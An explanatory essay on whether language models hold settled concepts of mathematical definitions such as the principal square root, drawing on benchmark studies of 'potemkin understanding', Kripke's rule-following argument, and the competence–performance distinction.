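# Whether Language Models Represent Mathematical Definitions or Only Apply Them Inconsistently

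## The question and its two test cases

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked what the symbol √ means, a model can correctly answer that √a is the non-negative number whose square is a. Suppose that a few lines later, in a problem where x is negative, it simplifies √(x²) to x. This contradicts its own definition, because √ never gives a negative number. The model may have no settled concept of a square root, only a stock of phrases that tend to occur around the symbol. It may have a concept that differs from the definition it gave. Or it may have the right concept but apply it unreliably, as people do. Which explanation is right determines how well a model's next calculation can be predicted from its correct definition.

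The √(x²) exchange is an illustration. There seems to be no published controlled study of that identity in language models, or of the rule that real squares are never negative, but researchers have recorded similar errors. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, multiple-choice exercises from an algebra textbook. When it made a conceptual error, they asked it to describe the concept behind the exercise, and in most cases it gave an accurate definition. One exercise tested the rational root theorem: if a fraction p/q in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. The exercise swapped the numerator and denominator. GPT-4o misjudged it, then stated the theorem correctly.

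*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) describes a model that misapplied a square-root rule it had just stated correctly. The model had to simplify √(2.5² − 0.7²)/(2.7 − 2.5), which equals 12. It correctly reached √5.76/0.2 and wrote down the rule √a/√b = √(a/b). On the next line, it put 0.2 under the root without squaring it, which gave √(5.76/0.2) = √28.8, and answered 5.36. The rule requires a root in the denominator, and 0.2 is √0.04, so the step should have been √(5.76/0.04) = √144 = 12.

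### The square root and the absolute value

Every positive number has two square roots. For example, both 3 and −3 give 9 when squared. The principal square root is the non-negative one. For a real number a ≥ 0, √a is the number r such that r ≥ 0 and r² = a. There is only one such number, because if r and s are both non-negative and r² = s², then (r − s)(r + s) = 0, so r = s or r = −s. In the second case, both must be 0, so r = s again.

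"√9" and "the solutions of x² = 9" mean different things. Weisstein's *Principal Square Root* gives 3 as the principal square root of 9, although 3 and −3 are both square roots of 9. The equation x² = 9 factors as (x − 3)(x + 3) = 0, so it has two solutions, which mathematicians write as x = ±√9. They need the ± because √9 is only 3. The entry *square root* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, makes the same distinction more generally. It defines a square root of y as anything whose square is y, while a square root function picks one square root for each y that has any.

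Picking the non-negative one is a convention. By 1898 the textbook authors Fischer and Schwatt were calling the positive root the principal root and reserving √a for it, as *Solving parametric radical equations with depth 2 rigorously* (2020) recounts. Once the convention is in place, though, what follows from it is no longer a matter of choice. Take x = −3. Then x² = 9 and √9 = 3, so √(x²) is 3, which is −x and not x. In general:

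- If x ≥ 0, then x is itself a non-negative number whose square is x², so √(x²) = x.
- If x < 0, then −x is positive and (−x)² = x², so √(x²) = −x.

The absolute value |x| is defined as x when x ≥ 0 and −x when x < 0, so √(x²) = |x| for every real x. Texas A&M University's textbook chapter *0.2 Simplifying Radicals* gives this as the general rule and allows plain x only when the reader knows that x ≥ 0. It simplifies √(t² − 10t + 25) to |t − 5| for the same reason. At t = 1, the root is √16 = 4, but t − 5 is −4.

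The wrong rule, √(x²) = x, agrees with the right one on every non-negative number, so a test that uses only positive values cannot detect it.

### Squares of real numbers

The other test case is the theorem that x² ≥ 0 for every real number x. The proof has three cases, because a real number is positive, zero or negative. If x is positive, x² is a product of two positive numbers and so is positive. If x = 0, then x² = 0. If x is negative, then x = −p for some p > 0. Since (−p)·p + p·p = (−p + p)·p = 0, the product (−p)·p is −p². Since (−p)(−p) + (−p)·p = (−p)(−p + p) = 0, the product (−p)(−p) is the opposite of −p², which is p². So x² = p², which is positive.

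The rule fails in the complex numbers, which extend the reals with a number i for which i² = −1. The algebra in the proof still holds, but the opening claim that every number is positive, zero or negative does not. If i were either positive or negative, i² would be positive, and i is not zero. No ordering of the complex numbers can therefore respect arithmetic in the way the ordering of the reals does. The identity for roots also fails, because √(−1) = i by the usual convention, so √(i²) = i, while |i| = 1.

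Both rules therefore assume that x is real, which people often leave unsaid. The meaning of √ is also a convention, so somebody who writes √9 = ±3 might be following a different one. No convention makes the square of a real number negative, although the notation can cause confusion, because −4² means −(4²) and equals −16, while (−4)² equals 16.

### Four states behind one wrong answer

Suppose a model writes √(x²) = x for a negative x. An examiner then asks it ten new questions, each stating that x is real and that √ means the non-negative root. Five involve the square of a negative number, such as √((−5)²), and five involve the square of a positive number. The answers the examiner should expect depend on the state of the model that led to the first error.

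If the model has no concept of the square root, its answers will depend on incidental features of the question. Some will be right by luck. The errors will follow no mathematical rule, and rewording a question may well change the answer. This state is hard to recognise from a single example. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) had to find n from √400 = √81 + √n. It wrote 400 = 81 + n and answered 319. A version with 62 billion parameters worked out 20 = 9 + √n and got 121, which is right. The smaller model may have simply dropped the root signs, or it may have applied a definite false rule, that √a + √b = √(a + b), which also gives 319.

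A definite false rule is a stable misconception, and an examiner can predict the wrong answers it produces. A model that holds √(x²) = x for all real x will get the five positive questions right and the five negative ones wrong, answering √((−5)²) = −5, for example. Research on students has found many errors like this. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented misconceptions into small programs that generate the wrong working a student would produce. A student who thinks that √(a² + b²) = a + b evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 as 13. Asked for the straight-line distance after a walk of 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, the same student will answer 11 blocks instead of about 8.5. The walking question contains no root sign, so it helps distinguish a belief about roots, which would carry over to it, from a habit of cancelling symbols, which would not. Both of the present test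 cases have an entry in the collection, one for students who take √n to mean ±√n and one for students who think that a negative times a negative is negative.

A system that has the concept but occasionally slips in applying it should get perhaps nine of the ten questions right, and it will probably succeed on a second attempt at the one it missed. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* contains a plausible example of such a slip. Another version of the model, after further training on worked examples, tried the same fraction and applied a valid rule to the roots. It then made an addition error unrelated to square roots, writing 2.5 + 0.7 as 3 instead of 3.2, and answered 11.55.

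The remaining possibility is that the model read the question differently. OpenStax's *9.1 Simplify and Use Square Roots*, another textbook chapter, assumes throughout that variables under a root are non-negative, which makes √(9x²) = 3x correct. Crisan (2014), in *The case of the square root*, reports that British school materials gave different values for √16. Some gave 4 or −4, and only a handful gave 4 alone. A model that learned from such texts has probably met several conventions. If the original question left out the condition on x, the model should answer all ten of the examiner's questions correctly, because they include it. Occasional slips would produce nearly the same result. To tell the two explanations apart, the examiner can remove the conditions again. Errors from a different reading should then return, always in the same direction, while slips should stay rare and scattered.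 Ten questions are a small sample, and separating the two properly would take many repetitions and some statistics.

People also do not always fit one of the four descriptions. In *What can be more challenging than square-rooting from squared things?*, Kontorovich (2019) studied eleven students on a pre-university course in Israel. One of them, Anna, gave two opposite roots whenever the number under the root sign was an ordinary perfect square, so that √169 was ±13. When the question displayed the square, as in √(10²), she rewrote the root as a power of one half, cancelled the exponents and gave a single answer. Her errors were too regular to be slips, but they did not come from a single false rule, since the rule she used depended on the notation.

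Crisan describes a similar case, that of Jan, one of eight trainee teachers. Drawing on her university analysis course, Jan argued to her group that only the positive root is acceptable. In written feedback to fictional pupils, she then told a Year 8 pupil that √(7²) = ±7 and a Year 13 pupil that it can only be 7. Five of the eight trainees eventually decided to keep the school practice of writing √16 = ±4. A language model might also have many partial procedures but no single definition, and its answer might change with the apparent audience.

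### How a language model produces an answer

The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* explains that a language model trains on vast collections of text and responds by predicting sequences of words. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates the list at each position using information from earlier positions. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

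The program usually then samples, meaning that it picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose a model gives |x| a probability of 0.9 as the continuation of "√(x²) =" and x a probability of 0.1. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, even though the model is the same in every run. The four states describe the distribution of answers, and a single answer is only one draw from it.

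Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. These steps serve as working memory because each new token depends on all the text before it, including any mistakes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) records a conversation about the domain of √(√(x² − 16) − 3), meaning the real values of x for which the expression makes sense. The inner root must be at least 3, so x² must be at least 25. The model moved the 3 inside the inner root and worked with x² − 19 ≥ 0. The user pointed out the mistake, but five more attempts to correct it also failed. These failures may reflect a stable misconception, but the attempts were not independent, because each retry had the earlier failures in its input. The examiner's ten questions should therefore each be asked in a fresh conversation.

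### Stating, applying and representing

A model states a definition when it produces a sentence that expresses it, and applies the definition when it uses it to classify an object, compute a value, give an example or take a step in a proof. Gao and colleagues showed that GPT-4o could state a definition it had just failed to apply. Stating and applying are both observable behaviour, but whether the model *represents* the definition is a question about its hidden states. The word "represents" needs defining because researchers use it in very different senses.

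Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort these senses into three levels. In the loosest sense, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, much as a heart rate represents excitement. In a stricter sense, the information must also be useful and in a form that the rest of the system could use. In the strictest sense, the system must actually use it. The differences matter here because a hidden state could clearly encode that x is negative and still have no effect on what the model writes after "√(x²) =".

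Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a more exact version. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in that behaviour. Robust behaviour persists under small changes in circumstances. "Information" is used in its technical sense, the amount by which R reduces uncertainty about z, or H(z) − H(z|R), where H measures average uncertainty. If x is negative in half of a set of problems, there is one bit of uncertainty about its sign, and a hidden state that reveals the sign removes the whole bit. Yetman holds that the four conditions together are enough for representation, but does not claim that each is necessary, and leaves open whether such representations are concepts.

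A state represents something when it carries information about it and that information guides behaviour. The sign of x, however, is only one part of the definition of √. For a model to represent the definition itself, the link between "this number is negative" and "so the root is its opposite" would have to guide its answers across many problems, including both √((−5)²) and √(t² − 10t + 25) at t = 1.

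Representation does not require correct answers. Yetman gives the example of a traveller who reliably gets lost because they hold a map of Toronto the wrong way round, but who still has a map. By the same reasoning, a model could represent the sign of x and still write √(x²) = x every time.

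## The view that contradictory answers show there is no settled concept

Someone who has the concept of a square root can at least tell the root of a number from other numbers. They will accept √25 = 5, reject √25 = −5 and, with a little care, work out that √((−5)²) is also 5. The definition is useful because it settles such cases. If a student recites it and then writes √((−5)²) = −5, the definition apparently had no influence on the calculation, and a teacher has reason to doubt that the student understands it.

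Contradictory answers give more reason to doubt that a language model has a settled concept than that a student does. If 19 in 20 students who understand √ can state its definition, but only 1 in 20 of those who do not, then a correct definition is good evidence of understanding, because a student who understands is 19 times as likely to give one. A model has trained on many copies of the definition and could probably reproduce it whether or not it could do anything else with roots. Its correct definition is therefore very weak evidence, and nearly all the evidence must come from how it handles particular cases. A model with a settled concept, right or wrong, would classify those cases the same way from one question to the next. If its answers conflict, there is little evidence that it has such a concept.

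Tanswell and Berg (2025) write in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that early models could reliably produce the classic proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. When asked to prove the same of √3, √8 or √23, which takes some extra mathematics, these models often failed or wrote something incoherent. Newer models do much better, but the early ones show how a model can produce a correct text without the understanding that would normally come with it. Tanswell and Berg also quote Arkoudas, who tested GPT-4 on logic puzzles in 2023. He argued that a person who made the same errors consistently under repeated questioning would clearly lack basic concepts such as logical entailment, so the errors were not merely careless.

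### Keystone questions

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this line of thought. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each string in X that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations possible for people, and F_l the set possible for language models.

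A keystone set is a smallest set of strings that distinguishes the correct interpretation of a concept from every human misunderstanding of it. Formally, if a human interpretation f in F_h agrees with the correct interpretation f* on every string in the set, then f = f*. Such sets can be small because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of structured ways. For instance, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

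Square roots illustrate this if we assume that people hold only three interpretations of √: the correct one, the belief that √n means ±√n, and the belief that √(x²) = x for every x, with the usual answers for plain numbers such as √9.

| Interpretation | "√9 = −3" | "√((−5)²) = 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| √n means ±√n | 1 | 1 |
| √(x²) = x for every x | 0 | 0 |

The two strings together form a keystone set. Each false belief leads a person to answer wrongly on one of them, so an examiner needs to ask only these two questions. Neither string alone would expose every false belief.

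The examiner cannot stop there with a language model, because the model may be capable of interpretations that no person holds. It might judge both strings correctly and still mishandle any root that appears in a fraction. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages. A model has it when its f agrees with f* on a keystone set but differs from f* on other strings, which are called "potemkins". Keystone questions are a valid test of models if F_l = F_h, or if F_l is merely a subset of F_h. People who test models with exams written for humans assume that this condition holds, usually without saying so.

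The framework describes a model's interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives one answer per string. But a model that samples its output may accept √9 = −3 in one run and reject it in the next, so no single f describes it. A model that consistently applies a false rule does have an f, but an incorrect one. A single potemkin is not enough to distinguish these two models from each other, or either from a model that errs once in a thousand questions. Showing that a concept is unsettled requires evidence that the model gives contradictory answers.

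### The benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition of a concept as its keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts, graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2 per cent correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama-3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1. The concepts came from literary techniques (12), game theory (9) and psychological biases (11), and none came from algebra. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, is the closest to the square root because its terms have exact definitions.

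There were three tasks:

- **Classifying.** The model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, psychologists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating.** The model produced an instance under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
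- **Editing.** The model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

For concepts that the model had defined correctly, the published failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

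The 0.55 for classification means that the models got about 28 per cent of the examples wrong. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 correspond to guessing. The figures for the other two tasks were not doubled, so the models failed at about 40 per cent of each. The table's caption mentions rescaling only for classification, and the published standard errors support this reading. A proportion p estimated from n answers has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). Each model generated 32 instances, so an undoubled rate of 0.40 should have a standard error of about 0.09, which is the published value. If 0.40 were a doubled 0.20, the standard error would be about 0.14. The same check suggests that the editing figures were not doubled either, while the classification figures fit only if they were.

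A model can fail some of these questions even if it grasps the concept. One game theory task asked for a game with a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players choose at random with specified odds and neither can gain by changing their own. For player 1 to choose the first action with probability 0.3, the payoffs must leave player 2 indifferent between two options. If player 2's payoffs are a and b when player 1 takes the first action, and c and d when player 1 takes the second, the condition is 0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d. Setting a − b = 7 and d − c = 3 works. Someone who fully understood the equilibrium could still get this wrong. The Reddit labels have a different problem. Each was the majority verdict of three psychologists, so whenever they split two to one, one of the experts would have failed the question.

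### Do the models contradict themselves?

Mancoridis and colleagues saw that high error rates could come from "slightly misaligned but internally consistent" concepts, so they also tested for self-contradiction. They asked a model to produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then showed it the result in a separate query and asked whether it was an instance. They tested the original seven models and two more from OpenAI, o1-mini and o3-mini. As before, the score was twice the rate of disagreement. The average score was 0.22, so the two answers conflicted in about 11 per cent of cases.

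Individual models differed widely from that average. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent, while none of the other seven exceeded 10 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out long reasoning before answering, contradicted itself in only 2 per cent, although it misclassified almost a quarter of the examples the researchers supplied.

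An unsettled concept should produce both kinds of failure. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit that description and are the best evidence for the view, but DeepSeek-R1 does not fit it. DeepSeek-R1 may have held firm but mistaken concepts, or it may have chosen easy examples for itself and then struggled with the harder ones it was given. Even GPT-4o's contradictions can be read in more than one way. When it wrote a line that did not rhyme and then said so, it judged the line correctly but failed to write a rhyme, which does not by itself show that it had no concept of rhyme.

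The researchers' other procedure needs no human grading of the new questions. They took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, and kept those a model answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers in new queries. Because a model might approve every answer, the researchers also had it write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The rate at which its grades differed from the expected ones, doubled as before, was 0.62.

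"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes 0.62 as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and both count as misunderstanding. If it approves a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error. This reasoning supports a bound of 31 per cent, the share of verdicts that went wrong, but not 0.62, which is twice that. It also treats every mistake as conceptual, which the paper's own example puts in doubt. Claude wrote a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answered that they were third cousins, then failed to endorse that answer when grading it. The answer was right, because the brothers are the pair's great-grandfathers, so the two people share great-great-grandparents. A model that rejects this answer may have miscounted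 the generations while still knowing what a third cousin is.

### People who can recite a definition they do not use

The keystone argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mathematics teachers have long known that this is often false. In 1981 the education researchers David Tall and Shlomo Vinner introduced two terms for the problem. A *concept definition* is the words that specify a concept. A *concept image* is everything a person associates with the concept, including pictures, examples, properties and procedures. Only part of the image is active at any moment, so conflicting parts can coexist for years if no question brings them together.

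The definition of √ includes the word "non-negative". The image may include the solutions of x² = 9, which come with a ± sign, and the idea that a root undoes a square. A student who writes √25 = ±5 is drawing on the first association, and one who writes √((−5)²) = −5 is drawing on the second. Either student might still be able to recite the definition. Jan, the trainee teacher in Crisan's study, had argued that only the positive root was acceptable before she told a younger pupil that √(7²) = ±7. She may have been adapting to what schools teach, but taken at face value, her answers have exactly the form that Mancoridis and colleagues call irreconcilable with anything a human would say, so their claim is too strong for this concept at least.

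Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding. We might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula, they say, until we had seen the student apply it a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystone sets, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. Models that passed these harder tests were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly, which was the standard for understanding the concept. This is evidence that the problem goes beyond a poor choice of keystone. But the standard is strict, since even a system that is right nine times in ten will usually miss at least one of ten questions.

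Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. To answer the objection that the tasks might also be too hard for people, they give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some of these are persuasive, since it is hard to imagine many people explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failing to find a rhyme. But a human baseline would require giving the same tasks, on the same 32 concepts, to people who had defined the concepts correctly. The models' 28 per cent failure rate on classification would look like a different kind of understanding if those people failed 5 per cent of the time, but quite ordinary if they failed 25 per cent.

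### Evidence from mathematics and from newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the benchmark on models from 2026. Language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the benchmark's failure rates are not good evidence about current models. Several related experiments help fill the gap, though some also used older or smaller models.

Gao and colleagues tested small models on 1,110 multiple-choice questions about linear algebra. They shuffled the answer options to make three more versions of each question, and gave credit only if a model got all four versions right. Qwen2-Math-7B's score fell from 74 to 46 per cent, and Llama-3-8B's from 45 to 20 per cent. If the four answers were independent, Qwen's score would have dropped to about 31 per cent and Llama's to 4, whereas a model with fixed answers would not have dropped at all. Both scores were between these extremes,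 so the models had some stable grasp of the material, but the order of the options also affected their answers.

A more demanding test changes the definition itself. *TaoBench* (2026) gave theorem-proving models problems stated in the terms of Mathlib, a standard library of formal mathematics, and matching problems that rebuilt the core concepts from equivalent definitions. Accuracy was substantially lower on the rebuilt problems across model families and sizes, which the paper attributes more to the unfamiliar formulations than to extra difficulty. A mathematician would also be slower with an unfamiliar definition, but should eventually recognise the same concept. The result suggests that part of what these provers learned was specific to one formulation of the concepts. The paper tested only publicly available provers.

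Outside mathematics, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model scored 99.4 per cent on identifying mental states and 27.5 per cent on applying them. This gap is larger than any in the earlier benchmark, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On another set, the gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at applying mental states than at identifying them.

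Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on definitions alone. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. All five models were much better at rejecting the false definitions than at accepting the genuine ones, although the researchers had expected them to accept the genuine ones almost perfectly and miss many of the subtle falsehoods. Most models looked for faults and sometimes invented them, while Opus 4.6 tended to notice problems but accept the definition anyway. A model biased towards answering "incorrect" will catch most falsehoods without understanding them, so high accuracy on the false definitions alone is little evidence of understanding. But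 random confusion would not produce such a consistent bias.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) also reports regular errors. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about texts that give a familiar word a special meaning, and removed the passage that defined it. The models often kept giving the same wrong answer, which is consistent with a settled concept that is wrong for the text. Restoring the definition corrected most errors in artificial texts but only about half of those in real contracts, so the models evidently did not always use the right definition even when they had it.

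### Plus and quus

All of this evidence concerns errors. A philosophical argument reaches a similar conclusion about systems that have made none. It comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and it starts with a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different operation, *quus*:

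- x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both addition and quus. If they meant quus, the answer to 68 + 57 consistent with their past use is 5. Kripke accepts that 68 + 57 = 125, but asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition, and argues that their finite history of use cannot supply one. If someone replies that the person was always disposed to answer 125, the sceptic can ask what makes this a disposition to add, since it too has shown itself in only finitely many cases.

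Quus is artificial, but the false rule √(x²) = x is a natural equivalent. If a student has only worked with positive x, their past answers fit this rule as well as they fit the correct one, √(x²) = |x|.

Tanswell and Berg apply the argument to trust in mathematical models. They suppose that a future model has passed every test of reliability. It still learned from a finite number of examples, and infinitely many patterns fit those examples. The model might, for instance, treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. They argue that past agreement with mathematicians therefore cannot guarantee that a model will keep using a symbol as they do, so a proof from a model gives at best probable grounds for belief. They do not claim that a model follows such a rule, or any rule. A random number generator could happen to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 without following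 "add 2".

A program that checks formal proofs would reject 2 + 2 = 5 on any line. Tanswell and Berg reply that if a model also translates an ordinary proof into formal language, the translation could go wrong in the same way. This worry is much weaker when people have written the formal statement themselves and the model supplies only the proof, because the checker then determines what the symbols mean. The check ensures that the theorem has been proved, but it doesn't show whether the model shares the concepts in it.

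### A test built on Kripke's argument

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested the argument experimentally in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They reason that if a model has learned addition, its accuracy should decline at most gradually as numbers get longer, because the rule stays the same. A model that has learned something closer to quus should fail abruptly once numbers exceed the lengths it saw in training. Models trained on additions up to a fixed length were almost perfect within that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Several published remedies increased the length at which the collapse occurred, but none eliminated it.

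They also tested ten existing models. Those named in the main results are openly available and have at most 70 billion parameters, so they do not include the strongest models of 2026. In one experiment, a model read a word problem about a woman who collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply that formula to a problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved such problems directly 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of the time. When they had to write the formula and then apply it, their scores were 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. With much larger numbers, their scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 problems. It applied the formula correctly to 181 of them with ordinary numbers, but to only 90 with the largest numbers.

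Another experiment gave the models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent with five digits to 39 per cent with 35, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 per cent to zero. Occasional slips would also cause a decline. If a model has the same small chance of error at every digit and gets five digits right 90 per cent of the time, it should get 35 right with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. Qwen's 39 per cent is not far below that, so slips could explain most of its decline. The same calculation predicts 0.82⁷, or about 25 per cent, for Llama, so its score of zero suggests that something else failed as the numbers grew.

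Of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit answers, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps it had been told to follow. The model presumably reached the others by adding in some different way. A correct answer was therefore poor evidence that it had applied the stated rule. This does not prove that the model lacked the concept of addition, since people also ignore the method they are told to use when they know another.

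No experiment of this kind can answer Kripke's sceptic, because a model that succeeded at 35 digits might still fail at 36. Barman and colleagues likewise argue that success on any finite set of harder cases is not enough.

### Whether the argument counts equally against people

Kripke's original argument was about a person, and *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises it as a claim about the finite record of a person's past applications. If such a record leaves open whether a model means plus or quus, it also leaves this open for a mathematician. Anyone who concludes from this alone that models have no settled concepts must conclude the same about people.

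Tanswell and Berg therefore make the narrower claim that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows deviant concepts are rare among them and easy to correct. Models, they say, share much less with us, and their errors have often been strange and unpredictable. This is a reasonable basis for more caution about models, but it makes the argument depend partly on how erratically models behave, even though Tanswell and Berg say that their case would survive any improvement in reliability. If erratic behaviour became as rare in models as it is among mathematicians, only the differences in biology and culture would remain, and it is unclear how much those should count, given that models learn from human writing. People are not always easy to correct either. Most of Crisan's trainee teachers discussed the convention for √ at length and still decided to keep √16 = ±4.

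In practice, people judge whether someone knows a concept by testing them. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, points out that people would say a nine-year-old who can multiply four-digit numbers perfectly knows multiplication. OpenAI's o1-mini could do that too, but its accuracy was only 69.2 per cent when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. Nobody tests children on problems that large, and most would probably do badly. A teacher can also check a child's working. The post suggests that this probably does not work for models, because the steps a model writes are also output and may not show how it reached its answer.

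Kripke's response to the sceptic was that a community decides what counts as following a rule by correcting those who depart from it. Barman and colleagues think this separates people from models, because speakers are continually corrected, while a model under test only answers a fixed list of questions. But a student in a written exam is in the same position as the model, and a model in conversation can be corrected too. The important question is whether correction works. In the conversation about the domain of √(√(x² − 16) − 3), the model failed five more times after the user pointed out its mistake. If models regularly kept failing after correction and students did not, Kripke's argument would count more heavily against the models.

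## The view that the concept is present and its use fails

A wrong answer is evidence that a model lacks a concept only if a model with the concept would be less likely to give it. Suppose a model with no concept of the square root gets √((−5)²) wrong half the time. If a model with the concept gets it wrong 1 time in 20, the model without the concept is ten times as likely to make an error. If something about the test makes the model with the concept fail 8 times in 20, the model without it is only 1.25 times as likely to make an error, so an error is almost no evidence that the concept is missing.

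People often make errors that don't show a lack of knowledge. Many who know that Noah built the Ark still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss this example in *Deflating Deflationism* and report that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. They argue that a failure is evidence against a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the system having that capacity. A model that writes √(x²) = x for a negative x may likewise represent the definition of the square root correctly but fail to apply it.

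### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky, in his 1965 book *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, distinguished competence, which is what speakers know of their language, from performance, which is what they do with it on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of native English speakers who occasionally say "swimmed" although they know the right form. They also lose track of sentences that nest several clauses inside one another, because their working memory runs out even though they know how clauses combine. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks knowledge of the language.

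Psychologists have used the distinction to design better experiments. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall or only that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore tried a test that required only looking. Babies watching puppet shows stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected unsupported things to fall.

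Firestone's main subject is image recognition. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, with definitions that do not mention knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers use the distinction to question a model's successes, by asking whether it had memorised the answer, but seldom ask whether something interfered when a model fails.

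### What could get in the way

One of the three kinds of obstacle Millière and Rathkopf describe is *auxiliary task demands*, the things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by showing it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and asking it to reply with the number of the better sentence. Or they can simply check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, apparently because judging sentences on request takes an additional skill. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding tests also lowered scores in analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning and word prediction, most of all for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

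With square roots, the extra demand is often algebra. To simplify √(t² − 10t + 25), a model must first factorise the expression under the root as (t − 5)². A model that answers |t + 5| has factorised wrongly but kept the root non-negative, while one that answers t − 5 has factorised correctly but not applied the definition. Only the first error is auxiliary, because Millière and Rathkopf require the extra demand to be conceptually independent of the ability under test. Allowing for a negative t − 5 is part of applying the definition, so the second error cannot be excused as auxiliary. An error on √((3 − π)²) may be excusable, because that problem also requires comparing 3 with π.

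Unequal preparation can have a similar effect. One study compared people and models on sentences with nested clauses. The people did better, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received nothing. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' input, the models matched or beat the people, even on deeper nesting. Students taking an algebra exam have likewise spent weeks with a teacher who uses one convention for √. A few examples such as √49 = 7 would show a model which convention applies, but not what to do with a negative x.

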